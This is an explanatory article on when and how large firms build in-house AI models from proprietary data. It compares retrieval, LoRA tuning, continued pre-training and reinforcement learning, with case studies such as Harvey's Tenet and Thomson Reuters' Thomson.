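# Why and when large firms build their own AI models on proprietary data

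## What a firm chooses between when it considers its own model

Most large firms that use artificial intelligence pay to use models that other companies have trained. A smaller number now train models on material that only they hold, such as legal commentary, engineering records or the corrections their specialists make to drafts. Most of these firms start with a model that anyone can download, train it further, and usually keep paying to use other models as well. Technology companies, investors and the firms themselves disagree about whether training their own models is worthwhile.

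### How companies make and sell models

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) estimates that a 600-page document contains roughly 256,000 tokens. The *weights* are the numbers inside the function that determine what it computes. Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion weights, as its name indicates.

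Training sets the weights in two stages. During *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text. At each position the model gives some probability p to the token that comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty −log p, averaged over all the text. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. After enough of these adjustments, the model has a good command of grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help predict text.

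A model fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Post-training* teaches it to do so. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, trains it on people's choices between pairs of answers, or uses reinforcement learning, which means setting it tasks, grading its attempts and adjusting the weights to make the better attempts more likely. For example, a lawyer produces post-training data by marking which of two contract summaries would serve a client better. Recent gains in AI ability come increasingly from this stage, according to a scientific assessment summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An ordinary firm can do useful post-training with far less computing than pre-training takes.

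An *outside lab*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, carries out both stages itself, keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and sells access. It charges for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model returns. A law firm that submits the 600-page document with a one-line question pays for about 256,000 input tokens, plus the tokens in the answer. The lab sets the price and decides how to change the model and when to retire it.

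The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, and anyone may download them, run them and train them further, within the licence. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen models, the Kimi models from the Chinese start-up Moonshot and Google's Gemma models. Moonshot's licence lets others build on Kimi K3, but companies that sell the model as a service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. An open-weight model need not be open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A firm that starts from such a model therefore cannot fully check what went into it.

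A *base model* is an existing model that a firm trains further. An *in-house model* is one whose weights the firm controls and has trained for its own work, whether the firm started from a base model or from scratch.

### Six options, from lightest to heaviest

Training is only one way to bring a firm's knowledge to bear on a model's answers, and it is the most laborious.

| Option | What the firm changes | Who controls the weights |
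|---|---|---|
| Prompting an outside model | The wording of each request | The outside lab |
| Retrieval | The documents that accompany each request | The outside lab, unless the firm runs an open-weight model |
| A lab's or cloud company's tuning service | The behaviour of a private copy of the provider's model | Usually the provider; the contract settles what the firm may do with the copy |
| Post-training an open-weight model | The model's behaviour and its skill at chosen tasks | The firm, within the base model's licence |
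| Continued pre-training plus post-training | What the model knows, as well as how it behaves | The firm, within the base model's licence |
| Training from scratch | Everything, including the design and the original training data | The firm |

Prompting means writing better requests. A bank might include its style guide whenever it asks a model to draft a letter. Retrieval adds a search step, in which software finds the tax rulings relevant to a question, for example, and sends them to the model with it. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a firm can correct a wrong document and get different answers the same day. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, recommends retrieval for information that changes often or is too large to put into weights.

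The search step belongs to the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions. When a model reviews a folder of contracts and writes a memo, the harness opens the files, runs the searches and saves the memo. A better harness can improve results with any model, whether the firm rents or owns it.

With a tuning service, the firm supplies examples or graded tasks and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. Lorica reports that Reddit has done this for content moderation with Amazon's Nova Forge. Microsoft sells a similar service called Frontier Tuning. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2026), promises customers a model "controlled by you". How much control the customer has depends on whether it can copy the weights out and run them somewhere else. If it cannot, it controls who uses the model and what data goes in,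 but the provider controls where the model runs and for how long.

### Three firms that trained their own

Each of the three heavier options has a prominent recent example, and these three cases recur in the sections that follow.

Harvey, a start-up that sells AI software to large law firms, post-trained the open-weight model Kimi K3 to make Tenet, which it announced in the second half of 2026. Harvey is valued at $15.5 billion, according to The Next Web, and counts OpenAI among its investors, but it lacks the century of records that a large incumbent might draw on. It instead hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files and to grade how well models handled them. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* rules out any use of customer data.

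Thomson Reuters went a step deeper with Thomson, a model it launched in August 2026. The company mainly sells software to lawyers, tax advisers and compliance departments. News is less than a tenth of its business, as its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, explained in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). Thomson starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and Thomson Reuters (2026) says it fully controls the model. It is first being used to review large sets of documents inside CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers.

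Before post-training, Thomson Reuters put its model through *continued pre-training*, which resumes the next-token prediction of pre-training on new text to change what the model knows. Lorica reports that the company used 200 billion tokens, selected from a far larger stock of legal, regulatory and news material. Changing a model this deeply risks *forgetting*, the loss of general abilities when a model trains on narrow material. In *Thomson*, the technical report on the model, Chen, Parker and colleagues found forgetting in one area. The score on coding tests fell from 43.9% for the base model to 39.9% for the finished one.

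Microsoft trains some models from scratch. In June 2026 it announced seven MAI models, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained without a base model or the outputs of other companies' models. In November it added seven more, which Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes largely on price. But its Decision-1.1 model uses Google's Gemma 4 as a base, according to Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (2026).

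Microsoft is also an unusual case because it sells models to other companies and, as GeekWire reports, has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic. Its main stated reason for building its own models is self-sufficiency, and it makes little mention of private records that only it holds when it describes the training data. So the MAI models are good evidence about dependence on suppliers but weaker evidence about the value of proprietary data.

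### What it means that outside labs lead on performance

Outside labs have the strongest models on the usual general tests, which include mathematics problems, programming tasks, science questions, and public votes on which of two answers people prefer. A firm's own work may be quite different from these tests. In *How we built Thomson* (2026), Kardos-Nyheim, who directs the research team behind the model, points out that his customers have narrower criteria, such as whether a citation holds up and whether the reasoning survives a partner's review.

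General and specialist tests can rank the same models differently. On the general tests that Chen and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 79.2% and Thomson 76.7%. On their legal tests, Thomson averaged 78.4% and Gemini 75.6%. The gaps are small and Thomson Reuters assembled the tests, so the results illustrate the point but don't prove that Thomson is the better legal model. A firm that wants to know which model suits it needs a *held-out test*, a set of tasks from its own work that it keeps out of training and uses to compare models. An insurer could set aside 300 claims that its adjusters have already settled and run every candidate model on them.

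General tests still matter to a firm that plans to build its own model, because they measure how good a base model it can get for free. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and estimates how long ago the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) reached the current scores of the best open-weight models. In May 2026 it put the gap at four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer count, dated December 3, 2026, which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

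Open models' lag behind closed ones does not shrink steadily, and it varies with the task. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the top closed model led the top open one by only 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in tests of hacking and cyber defence than Epoch's general average. Test scores may also overstate how good open-weight models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI research, argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who use them for new kinds of problems every day. If so, replacing a closed model with an open one sets a firm back by more than a few months when the model is a general assistant, and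 probably by less when it does one repetitive task.

A firm's own training time adds to the lag. Alibaba released Qwen3.5, Thomson's base model, in February 2026, six months before Thomson appeared in August. Chen and colleagues argue that the training more than made up for the delay. On their tests, the base model was roughly level with the best models of November 2025, and after training it beat several released in the first half of 2026.

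### The dispute, and the questions it turns on

Some argue that a firm should keep its knowledge in model weights it controls. Sequoia's *Own Your Intelligence* cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who says that a firm renting a model from a lab gives up knowledge as well as money, and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir and has urged businesses to "own the means of production". Others argue that the labs improve too fast for a firm's own model to stay useful. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, concedes that this used to be true, since a company could spend months training an open model only for the next lab release to wipe out the gain, but thinks the better open-weight models of 2026 have changed that. Hardly anyone in the argument is neutral, because Sequoia has invested in Harvey, while Microsoft and Thomson Reuters sell the models they praise and the labs profit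 from renting out theirs. In practice, the two sides differ less than their slogans suggest. Thomson Reuters uses *routing*, sending each request to whichever of several models suits it best, and Hron told Lorica that the company's own model, Thomson, handles only 5 to 10% of the computing work in CoCounsel. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones do the rest.

For any one firm, the choice comes down to these questions:

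1. In which parts of the work does the firm's own data add something that a general model lacks?
2. How deeply should the firm train: is post-training enough, or does the model need new knowledge as well?
3. Does the in-house model beat the best outside model on a held-out test, when both have the same documents and a good harness?
4. Can the firm keep its model useful as the labs release better ones, and move to a new base model without starting over?
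5. What does the whole effort cost, and what is the *break-even volume*, the number of tokens or tasks at which savings repay the cost of building? If a model costs $2 million to build and saves 10 cents on each contract it reviews, the answer is 20 million contracts.
6. What could go wrong if the firm relies on a supplier for prices, access and confidentiality, and how much of that risk would its own model remove?
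7. How should the firm divide its work and its money between in-house models and outside labs?

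## Finding the work where the firm's own data adds something

A firm's own data improves a model only where it contains something that the work requires and the model lacks. General models have already been trained on many published statutes, textbooks and software manuals, so training one on a firm's copies of these adds little. Much of a firm's private data is no use either, because it consists of duplicates, abandoned drafts and half-empty forms. The useful part may be small, and the easiest way to find it is to start from the tasks on which outside models fail.

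### Four kinds of proprietary data

Archives of contracts, case notes, research reports, manuals and source code can teach a model facts and vocabulary that never reached the public internet. Thomson Reuters, for example, has 175 years of material on law, tax, accounting and news, according to Kardos-Nyheim. Because an archive is text, a firm can also use it through retrieval.

Expert judgement teaches a model what counts as good work. It takes the form of corrections, choices between two drafts, and grading rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Parties negotiate it hard in most commercial agreements, but it rarely matters in a non-disclosure agreement. A model trained only on legal doctrine flags both as equally urgent, which wastes lawyers' time. Few firms have recorded this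 kind of knowledge. Thomson Reuters employs about 1,500 attorney-editors, but their published articles leave out most of the reasoning behind them, such as why an editor narrowed a claim or rejected a precedent.

Records of how people and software work show which searches they ran, which files they opened and where they went wrong. These records are especially useful for training an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Chen and colleagues logged the steps of their research system and found that the base model, Qwen3.5, skipped the search tools in 81.4% of its first responses to a set of news questions. A typical such response cited seven made-up web addresses. The team turned the logged steps into training pairs, in which the better response searched first and the worse one did not.

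A model can learn patterns of behaviour from records that are not text, such as payments, clicks and sensor readings. It can then identify fraudulent card payments or predict which film a subscriber will play next. Outside labs often don't sell models for this work, so the firm's alternative is usually its own older statistical model or a specialist supplier's product.

### Whether retrieval already captures the value

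For text, a firm should try retrieval before it trains anything. It gives the best outside model a tool to search the firm's documents and counts how many real tasks the model completes. If the model completes nearly all of them, training on the archive would add little. Otherwise, the failures show what to fix. If the search missed the right document, the firm needs a better search. If the model had the document but misused it, training might correct that. In other cases, no document contains the answer because only experienced staff know it.

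C3 AI, an American company that sells software for building business AI applications, found that giving models access to its documents was not enough. Developers on its platform describe data and operations in a proprietary Type System, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports that a model with retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's internal coding test. Adding agents and tools, which let a model search repeatedly and act on what it finds, raised the score of leading outside models to around 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes. The models had access to the information but had to keep looking it up, like a programmer who checks the manual for an unfamiliar language at every line.

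C3 AI later trained its own model, Narwhal, for coding on its platform, documentation and customer support, and has repeated the process over five generations of open models. Whether another firm should do the same depends partly on how much the two-minute wait matters. It is too long for a developer waiting for a suggestion but not for a job that runs overnight. The two pass rates come from C3 AI's own test and cover only the rented options, so they show how much room there was for improvement but not how much training improved the results.

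The case suggests that knowledge needs to be in the weights when a model uses it at almost every step, so that looking it up each time is slow or expensive, or when the model lacks the background to search for the right thing. Harvey found something similar with law firms' past work. Its researchers built a collection of fictional client matters of about 100 million tokens and tested how well models could find relevant precedents in it. Models with no background on the firm searched the same files afresh for every question. Harvey and a partner, Engram, then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the collection. It used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed and performed about as well as leading outside models at a tenth of the cost per query. But the trained model also used a million tokens of notes it had generated from the files, so some of the saving may come from the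 notes, which a rented model could use too.

Information that changes often is better left in documents, as Lorica advises, and so is anything a client will rely on, because someone must be able to check the source. Restricted files are also better kept out of training. A search tool can hide a file from staff who have no right to see it, but a model trained on that file can reveal what it learned to anyone who uses it.

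A firm can also train on its archive and search it, as Thomson Reuters does, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In blind comparisons by Chen and colleagues, lawyers chose between answers from the full Thomson system and from cut-down versions. On legal questions, they preferred the full system to a version with news search but no legal tools by 57% to 24%. Against the model with no tools, the full system won 41% of comparisons and lost 40%. This is puzzling, since removing every tool ought to hurt at least as much as removing some. The versions also differed in the instructions they received, and a lawyer's overall preference may not depend much on whether the citations are sound.

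### Turning an archive into training material

After deciding to train on its archive, Thomson Reuters chose 200 billion training tokens, about 1% of a pool of more than 19 trillion that included both public and proprietary data. Kardos-Nyheim says the company has used less than a tenth of its own content so far. His team found the material, checked that the company had the rights to it, cleaned it and removed duplicates. They then selected the data that measurably improved the model, rather than what looked relevant.

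The final mixture had three roughly equal parts: the company's own documents, new text that software generated from those documents, and general material such as web pages, mathematics and code, which limits how much the model forgets. The generated text is easier for a model to learn from than the original. For example, the software turned a court opinion on prison transfers, full of page marks and strings of citations, into a short case study of the legal questions, the rule and the outcome, followed by questions and answers.

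In a later stage, the team used documents as answer keys. A model read a passage and wrote a question that the passage answered, with every fact needed to solve it. Thomson then attempted the question without seeing the passage, while a second model that could see it gave hints. This let the team use material lawyers had written without needing lawyers to write the questions.

To set the proportions for this stage, the researchers trained models on many mixtures, tested each one, and used a statistical model to predict which mixture to try next. The resulting mixture beat the one that people had chosen by hand. Scores on document processing tended to rise with the share of synthetic document-review examples (a correlation of 0.68). Scores on understanding contracts tended to fall as the share of *Black's Law Dictionary* rose (a correlation of −0.51), although a legal dictionary seems an obvious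 source to include. The correlation doesn't prove that the dictionary did harm, because it made up only about 0.1% of the mixture and a larger share for one source means a smaller share for others. Still, the results show why a firm should measure the effect of its data instead of trusting its intuition.

Expert judgement took longer to collect. Partner-level lawyers spent months working full time to write rubrics for difficult research questions. Kardos-Nyheim explains that a good answer to such a question might need fifteen components, while a plausible but inadequate one might have nine. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between two model answers, each time for a client in a specified position and jurisdiction.

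Good lawyers often disagree about such choices. Kardos-Nyheim cites LEXam, a benchmark of legal reasoning, for which three legal experts separately scored the same answers on a ten-point scale. Their scores differed by almost two points on average, and their agreement was 0.49 on a measure called quadratic weighted kappa. This measure squares the gap between two experts' scores, so a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. It then compares the total with what chance would produce:

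κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The experts' 0.49 means their squared disagreement was about half what unrelated scores would have produced. A model trained on such scores without adjustment learns an average of their different standards, which may satisfy none of the experts.

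To reduce the problem, Chen and colleagues recommend that experts first score five to ten deliberately awkward examples separately, then compare results. A neutral expert settles any deadlock, and the team rewrites its instructions accordingly. Everyone then scores the full set separately and discusses only the items on which they differ. Kardos-Nyheim argues that if experts still disagree, the question is usually contested, and the model should learn that it is.

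### What a rival could buy

Harvey had no comparable archive and used no customer data, yet post-training improved its model. Harvey trained it on about 1,750 simulated assignments, each with a short request of the kind a partner might send, a folder of client documents, and a rubric that averaged 50 pass-or-fail points. The material was synthetic, public or produced by hired experts, many of them supplied by Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data. The trained model completed almost twice as many held-out tasks from Harvey's own legal benchmark as its base model, Kimi K3.

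This weakens the argument that an incumbent's data protects it from competitors. Kardos-Nyheim concedes that a law firm's collection of precedents gives it only a limited advantage, because documents circulate and deals become public. He argues that the advantage comes from what lawyers have learned over years of practice. But Harvey bought some of that experience, and another company with enough money could do the same.

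Hired experts are less able to supply facts about a particular firm, such as how it handled an earlier dispute for the same client, why it turned down a deal, or how its internal software behaves. A law firm's best candidates for training are therefore tasks that depend on its own history. Harvey's experiment with past client matters offers some support for this, though the matters were invented and a real firm's files are likely to be messier. A firm can test any kind of data by asking whether it would still be scarce if a rival hired a hundred good specialists for six months.

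### Payments, clicks and other records that are not text

A rival can't hire people to produce a billion real payment records. Language models also handle such records inefficiently. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) at the digital bank Nubank calculated that writing one transaction as text takes about 55 tokens, so a model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time can fit only 37 transactions. Their paper, *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describes nuFormer, which uses special tokens for amounts and dates and needs about a quarter as many tokens per transaction.

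NuFormer first learned to predict the next token in customers' transaction histories. The team then trained it further, together with 291 conventional measures such as average spending and credit-bureau scores, to predict which customers would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. They used 203 million training examples and tested the model on 2 million from a different period. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen customer who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen one who does not. NuFormer improved AUC by 1.25% relative to Nubank's existing model, which Braithwaite and colleagues say is about three times the gain of a typical successful upgrade. Nubank now uses nuFormer for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people.

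The improvement required no new source of data, because the old model already used summaries of the transactions that nuFormer uses directly. Nubank also tried starting from open language models, including two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These did slightly worse than its own model and took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train. The performance gap nearly disappears when the models are given similar numbers of transactions, which suggests that the language models did worse mainly because transactions written as text take up more room, so fewer fit in the input.

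Better evidence comes from a randomised test at the payments company Ant International, which Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*. Between June and October 2026, Ant randomly assigned live transactions to its new fraud model or to one of two existing models. All three worked under the same rules and could intervene on only 0.5% of transactions. Losses were 37.88% lower with the new model than with the older existing model, which uses decision trees, and 24.07% lower than with the other, a neural network. In the ten weeks when each model's own decisions took effect, chargebacks on card payments (payments reversed after a dispute) were 28% lower with the new model than with the decision trees. The new model differs from the existing ones in design as well as in training, so data alone does not explain these gains.

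Stripe, which processes payments for other companies, trained a model on tens of billions of transactions. It says the model raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals try out stolen card numbers on a merchant's site. Visa has also built models of this kind, and Starling Bank has announced one trained on 15 billion of its own transactions, for deployment in 2027, according to *EventGPT* (2026). Most businesses have far fewer transactions and may do better to buy. A shop that uses Stripe, for example, benefits from its model without training one.

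Language models can still be useful when the records refer to things that are easy to describe in words. *GenRec* (2026) explains how Netflix rewrites each member's viewing history as a conversation in which a user asks a recommender for suggestions and the reply is what the member watched. Netflix then post-trains a language model on these conversations. A language model can probably make better use of titles and synopses than of merchant codes and transaction amounts.

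### Why extra data helps less and less

Owning more data than anyone else does not guarantee a better model. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's forecasts of demand for its products. They separated two ways in which a retailer's data can grow: it can record each product for longer (T, the number of time periods) or sell more products (N). In theory, Bajari and colleagues write, the forecast error should shrink in proportion to

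1/√N + 1/√T

Each further improvement therefore takes much more data than the last. Going from 25 to 100 weeks of sales history halves the second term, from 0.2 to 0.1. Halving it again takes 400 weeks.

Forecasts for a product improved as its history lengthened, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Adding more products to a category hardly helped. Forecasts also improved over time for other reasons, which the economists took to be new models and better technology. A firm that judges its data by the number of records may therefore overestimate its value, because a million more customers with two purchases each may add less than longer histories for the customers it already has.

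Results from newer payment models partly support this. Han and colleagues tried pre-training on histories from two groups of merchants, one with an average of 29.5 events per history and the other with 7.8. When the second group had few labelled examples, pre-training on the first group's longer histories worked better than pre-training on the second group's own. The model caught 8.67% of risky transactions within the 0.5% limit, against 6.13% with the second group's own histories and 4.67% with no pre-training. With more labelled examples, the second group's own histories worked better than the first group's, and a mixture of the two worked best. Another business's data can apparently replace some of a firm's own.

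Amazon's flat result for additional products may not apply to larger models, which can apply what they learn from some customers to others. Nubank's model kept improving as its training examples grew from 5 million to 100 million, and the larger version gained more. Data also loses value as it ages. Revolut, a financial technology company, limited its training data to 25 months because older events reflect products and habits that no longer exist, as Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRAGMA*.

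### Whether the firm may train on the data

A firm may hold data it has no right to train on. A customer's contract may allow the firm to use documents only to provide a service. European data protection law restricts using personal data for purposes incompatible with the one the firm collected it for. Lawyers, doctors and banks also have duties of confidentiality. If a firm trains on a file by mistake, removing the file's influence from the model's weights usually means training again without it, while deleting a file from a search index takes seconds. A model trained on two clients' contracts might also reproduce one client's terms in an answer to the other.

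Thomson Reuters trained on material that it owns or has a licence to use, and Harvey left customer data out. Revolut couldn't do that, because its model learns customer behaviour. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe its 24 billion events, from 26 million users, as fully anonymised, but they also call the individual histories pseudonymised. Under European law, pseudonymised records, which replace names with codes, generally still count as personal data, while properly anonymised records do not. The researchers add that privacy rules and other regulations limit which information a bank can use for certain decisions.

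A firm that wants to use its customers' material can ask for permission in its contracts, or train a separate model for each customer that agrees. Harvey is working on the second approach and wants law firms to build specialised models of their own. Separate models keep one client's secrets from another, but each model learns from less data.

### Training with and without the proprietary data

None of the cases so far isolates what a firm's own data contributes, because training on public or purchased material can also improve a model. The clearest way to measure this is to train two copies of the same base model, one on a mixture that includes the proprietary data and the other on the same number of tokens, with public or synthetic material replacing that data. Both then take the same held-out test with the same search tools. If they score alike, the gain came from the training itself, and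 a rival could get it too.

Suppose an insurer runs this experiment on 300 settled claims. The two copies answer equally well on 255 of them. The copy that saw the insurer's records does better on 27 and the other copy does better on 18, a lead of nine claims, or three percentage points. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the insurer needs more test cases before it spends money based on this result.

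Published versions of the experiment isolate the effect of a firm's own data less well. Chen and colleagues compared models that had the same post-training, with and without continued pre-training beforehand. With enough continued pre-training, and after averaging the new weights with the old ones to recover lost abilities, the model did better on both legal and general tests. Gentler continued pre-training did not produce this benefit. But about a third of the added text was general material, and its quality also affects results. In separate trials on small models, replacing publicly available general material with a better selection raised coding scores by 5.4 points. The comparison therefore supports continued pre-training as a whole, but does not show how much of the benefit came from Thomson Reuters' archive.

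Revolut and Ant each compared a model pre-trained on many customer histories with an identical design trained only on examples of the task. Both versions used proprietary data, so these comparisons test whether the wider history helps, not whether a rival could match the result. The benefit varied greatly. At Revolut, pre-training improved the detection of likely defaulters by 13.0%, on a measure suited to rare events, but the prediction of recurring payments by only 0.6%. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' transactions, points out that Revolut's advantage over its older model for recurring payments also barely changed when the new model grew a hundredfold.

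Pre-training helped most where examples were scarce. Ant's Hong Kong payments business had only 732 positive training examples. With a tenth of the labels, the pre-trained model caught 27.75% of risky transactions within the 0.5% limit, while the model without pre-training caught 10.41% with all the labels. New products, new markets and rare kinds of fraud are therefore promising places to look for value in a firm's wider records.

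A firm can run a first version of the experiment cheaply. DatologyAI, which prepared the data for Thomson's continued pre-training, developed its method on open models with about 8 billion weights, using public text in place of the confidential archive. But results from a small model may not hold on a larger one. When Chen and colleagues took the best mixture of post-training data for a model with 35 billion weights and tried it on the full-size Thomson, it did worse than the mixture chosen by hand.

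## Choosing how deeply to train

Once a firm knows which of its data would add something to a base model, it has to decide how deeply to train. It can train a small add-on to the base model's weights, reward the model for better attempts at realistic tasks, resume pre-training on its own text, or build a model from scratch. Deeper training can teach a model more, but it takes more data and more specialists, and it can damage abilities the base model already had.

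### Light tuning with a small add-on

The cheapest method leaves the base model's weights as they are. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the firm freezes those weights and trains a much smaller set of new numbers. A model stores its weights in large tables. To each table W, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. At a *rank* of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 numbers, or about 3% as many. Training then needs much less memory, and a firm can use separate add-ons for different tasks with one copy of the base model.

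LoRA determines which parameters can change, but the firm still has to choose what to train them on. The simplest choice is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. It suits narrow jobs with a clear right answer, such as sorting insurance claims into categories or writing letters in the firm's standard format.

Supervised fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, can also correct how a model approaches a task. Harvey used it on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to improve its review of a company's documents before an acquisition. The model could hand parts of the reading to sub-agents but did so too rarely. After Harvey trained it on the model's own most thorough attempts, it met 60.1% of the grading criteria, up from 46.1%.

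Light tuning can improve a model on one task while making it worse at others. Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA tuning, and Lorica reports that the target tasks improved while other abilities deteriorated. Freezing the original weights did not prevent this, because the tuned model adds the LoRA update to those weights (W + BA) for every answer, including answers unrelated to the target task.

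### Why narrow training makes a model forget

The same weights help a model draft a contract, write code and keep an answer under 200 words. Training only on contracts changes those weights in whatever way reduces errors on contracts, without measuring the effect on the model's other abilities.

Some abilities fade sooner than others. Kardos-Nyheim cites research by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who found that the main loss is in following instructions. This is a problem for professional work. A client may want a memo that leaves out tax, covers only Scotland and follows a template, and a model that keeps its legal knowledge can still fail to follow all of those instructions.

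The usual remedy is to mix general material into the training data, a technique called replay. If λ is the share of general material, the training program then minimises

(1 − λ) × error on the firm's data + λ × error on general data

When general material is mixed with a firm's own data, a change that helps with contracts but ruins arithmetic raises the model's error on the general material, so training tends to avoid it. With too little general material, the model loses skills it already had, and with too much, the firm pays to train it on what it has already learned. About one-third of Thomson's mixture was general material.

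Replay works best when the general material resembles the data the base model was originally trained on, but developers of open-weight models rarely publish that data. Amazon, which sells a service that supplies such data for its own models, warns that training an open-weight model without it risks eroding basic skills such as instruction-following. A good substitute seems to prevent much of this damage, since Thomson lost little ability outside coding.

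To catch forgetting early, a firm has to test for it throughout training. Chen and colleagues used CapTrack, a set of general tests that keeps only 10 to 15% of the questions in each original test so that repeated runs take little compute. It compares each new version of the model with the base model, ability by ability.

### Reinforcement learning on graded attempts: Tenet

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to produce the good answer, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers. The model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

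advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If eight attempts at a memo average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attempt that scores 0.7 has an advantage of +2. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from the task, so the firm needs tasks that its model sometimes does well and sometimes badly.

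Harvey trained Tenet this way on its roughly 1,750 simulated legal assignments. In each attempt, the model gets a client's files and tools for searching, reading and drafting, and finishes by saving its documents. An attempt can take more than 1,000 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens. Another model, Kimi 2.6, then grades the documents against the assignment's rubric. Harvey chose Kimi 2.6 after comparing it with more powerful and more expensive models.

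The reward combines the share of criteria the model met with a measure of how many of the underlying legal issues it solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score. The bonus matters because a memo that meets 49 of 50 criteria but misses a filing deadline may be worthless to a lawyer. When the attempts in a group scored almost the same, Harvey had the judge mark them again, because training might otherwise reinforce random differences in marking.

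Harvey also designed the reward to favour the attempt that used fewer tokens when two attempts were of equal quality. For example, if two memos each meet 45 criteria, but one took 200,000 tokens and the other 400,000 because the model reread the same files, the first gets a higher reward and the model becomes more likely to work that way. Because the comparison applies at equal quality, the model has little to gain by stopping early with a worse memo. A smaller term in the reward favoured concise documents. According to Fireworks AI, whose platform Harvey used for the training, a test task costs $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with the base model, Kimi K3. The reward seems to have kept the cost per task roughly level while quality rose.

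Tenet's training changed only a rank-64 LoRA add-on, applied across all of Kimi K3, but it still used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. If the chips ran continuously, that is about 216,000 chip-hours, compared with about 88,000 on B200 chips for Thomson's entire final training run, including its continued pre-training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the models and chips differ and Harvey's total may include experiments. Tenet's approach was lighter than Thomson's mainly in that it needed less data. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute however few weights it changes, because the model has to carry out long tasks from start to finish thousands of times.

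In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever the grader rewards, including the grader's mistakes. Training can also collapse if the software that runs the model and the software that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities, because the errors build up. Harvey and Fireworks AI had to match the two closely.

Forgetting seems to have been mild. Fireworks AI reports no significant drop on tests of legal knowledge, though these tests are weak evidence of whether Tenet got worse at programming or foreign languages.

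Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach facts. If a model has never encountered a rule and none of its attempts at a task mentions the rule, there is nothing to reinforce. A firm whose model lacks background knowledge has to supply it through retrieval or continued pre-training.

### Continued pre-training: Thomson, step by step

Thomson Reuters built its model with no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and never used more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at once. The work took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5. A firm starting from scratch is unlikely to match that. Lorica describes a wider effort of about two years, and the company already had mature search products, its own tests, and specialists from Safe Sign Technologies, a start-up it bought in 2024.

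The team chose Qwen after comparing open models on those tests. They started from the version Alibaba had already post-trained because they wanted to keep its reasoning and tool-use skills. This made the next steps riskier, since continued pre-training tends to erode those skills.

The second step was to change the model's values. Qwen3.5 scored 51.5% on Thomson Reuters' own test of political neutrality, a problem for a company that owns a news agency. The company worked with researchers at Imperial College London to produce a realigned version called Snowdon. The researchers gave the model one set of prompts that triggered the unwanted behaviour and another that did not. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and subtracted the second set's average from the first's to get a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. They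 then edited the weights to weaken that direction, using an automated search to find edits that changed the model's other answers as little as possible.

Next, experts corrected or rewrote model answers to fit the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed set of principles. The researchers added synthetic corrections and trained the model to prefer the corrected versions. For the large model, the realignment run took about 210 chip-hours, so a firm that mainly objects to a base model's political slant can fix it with little compute.

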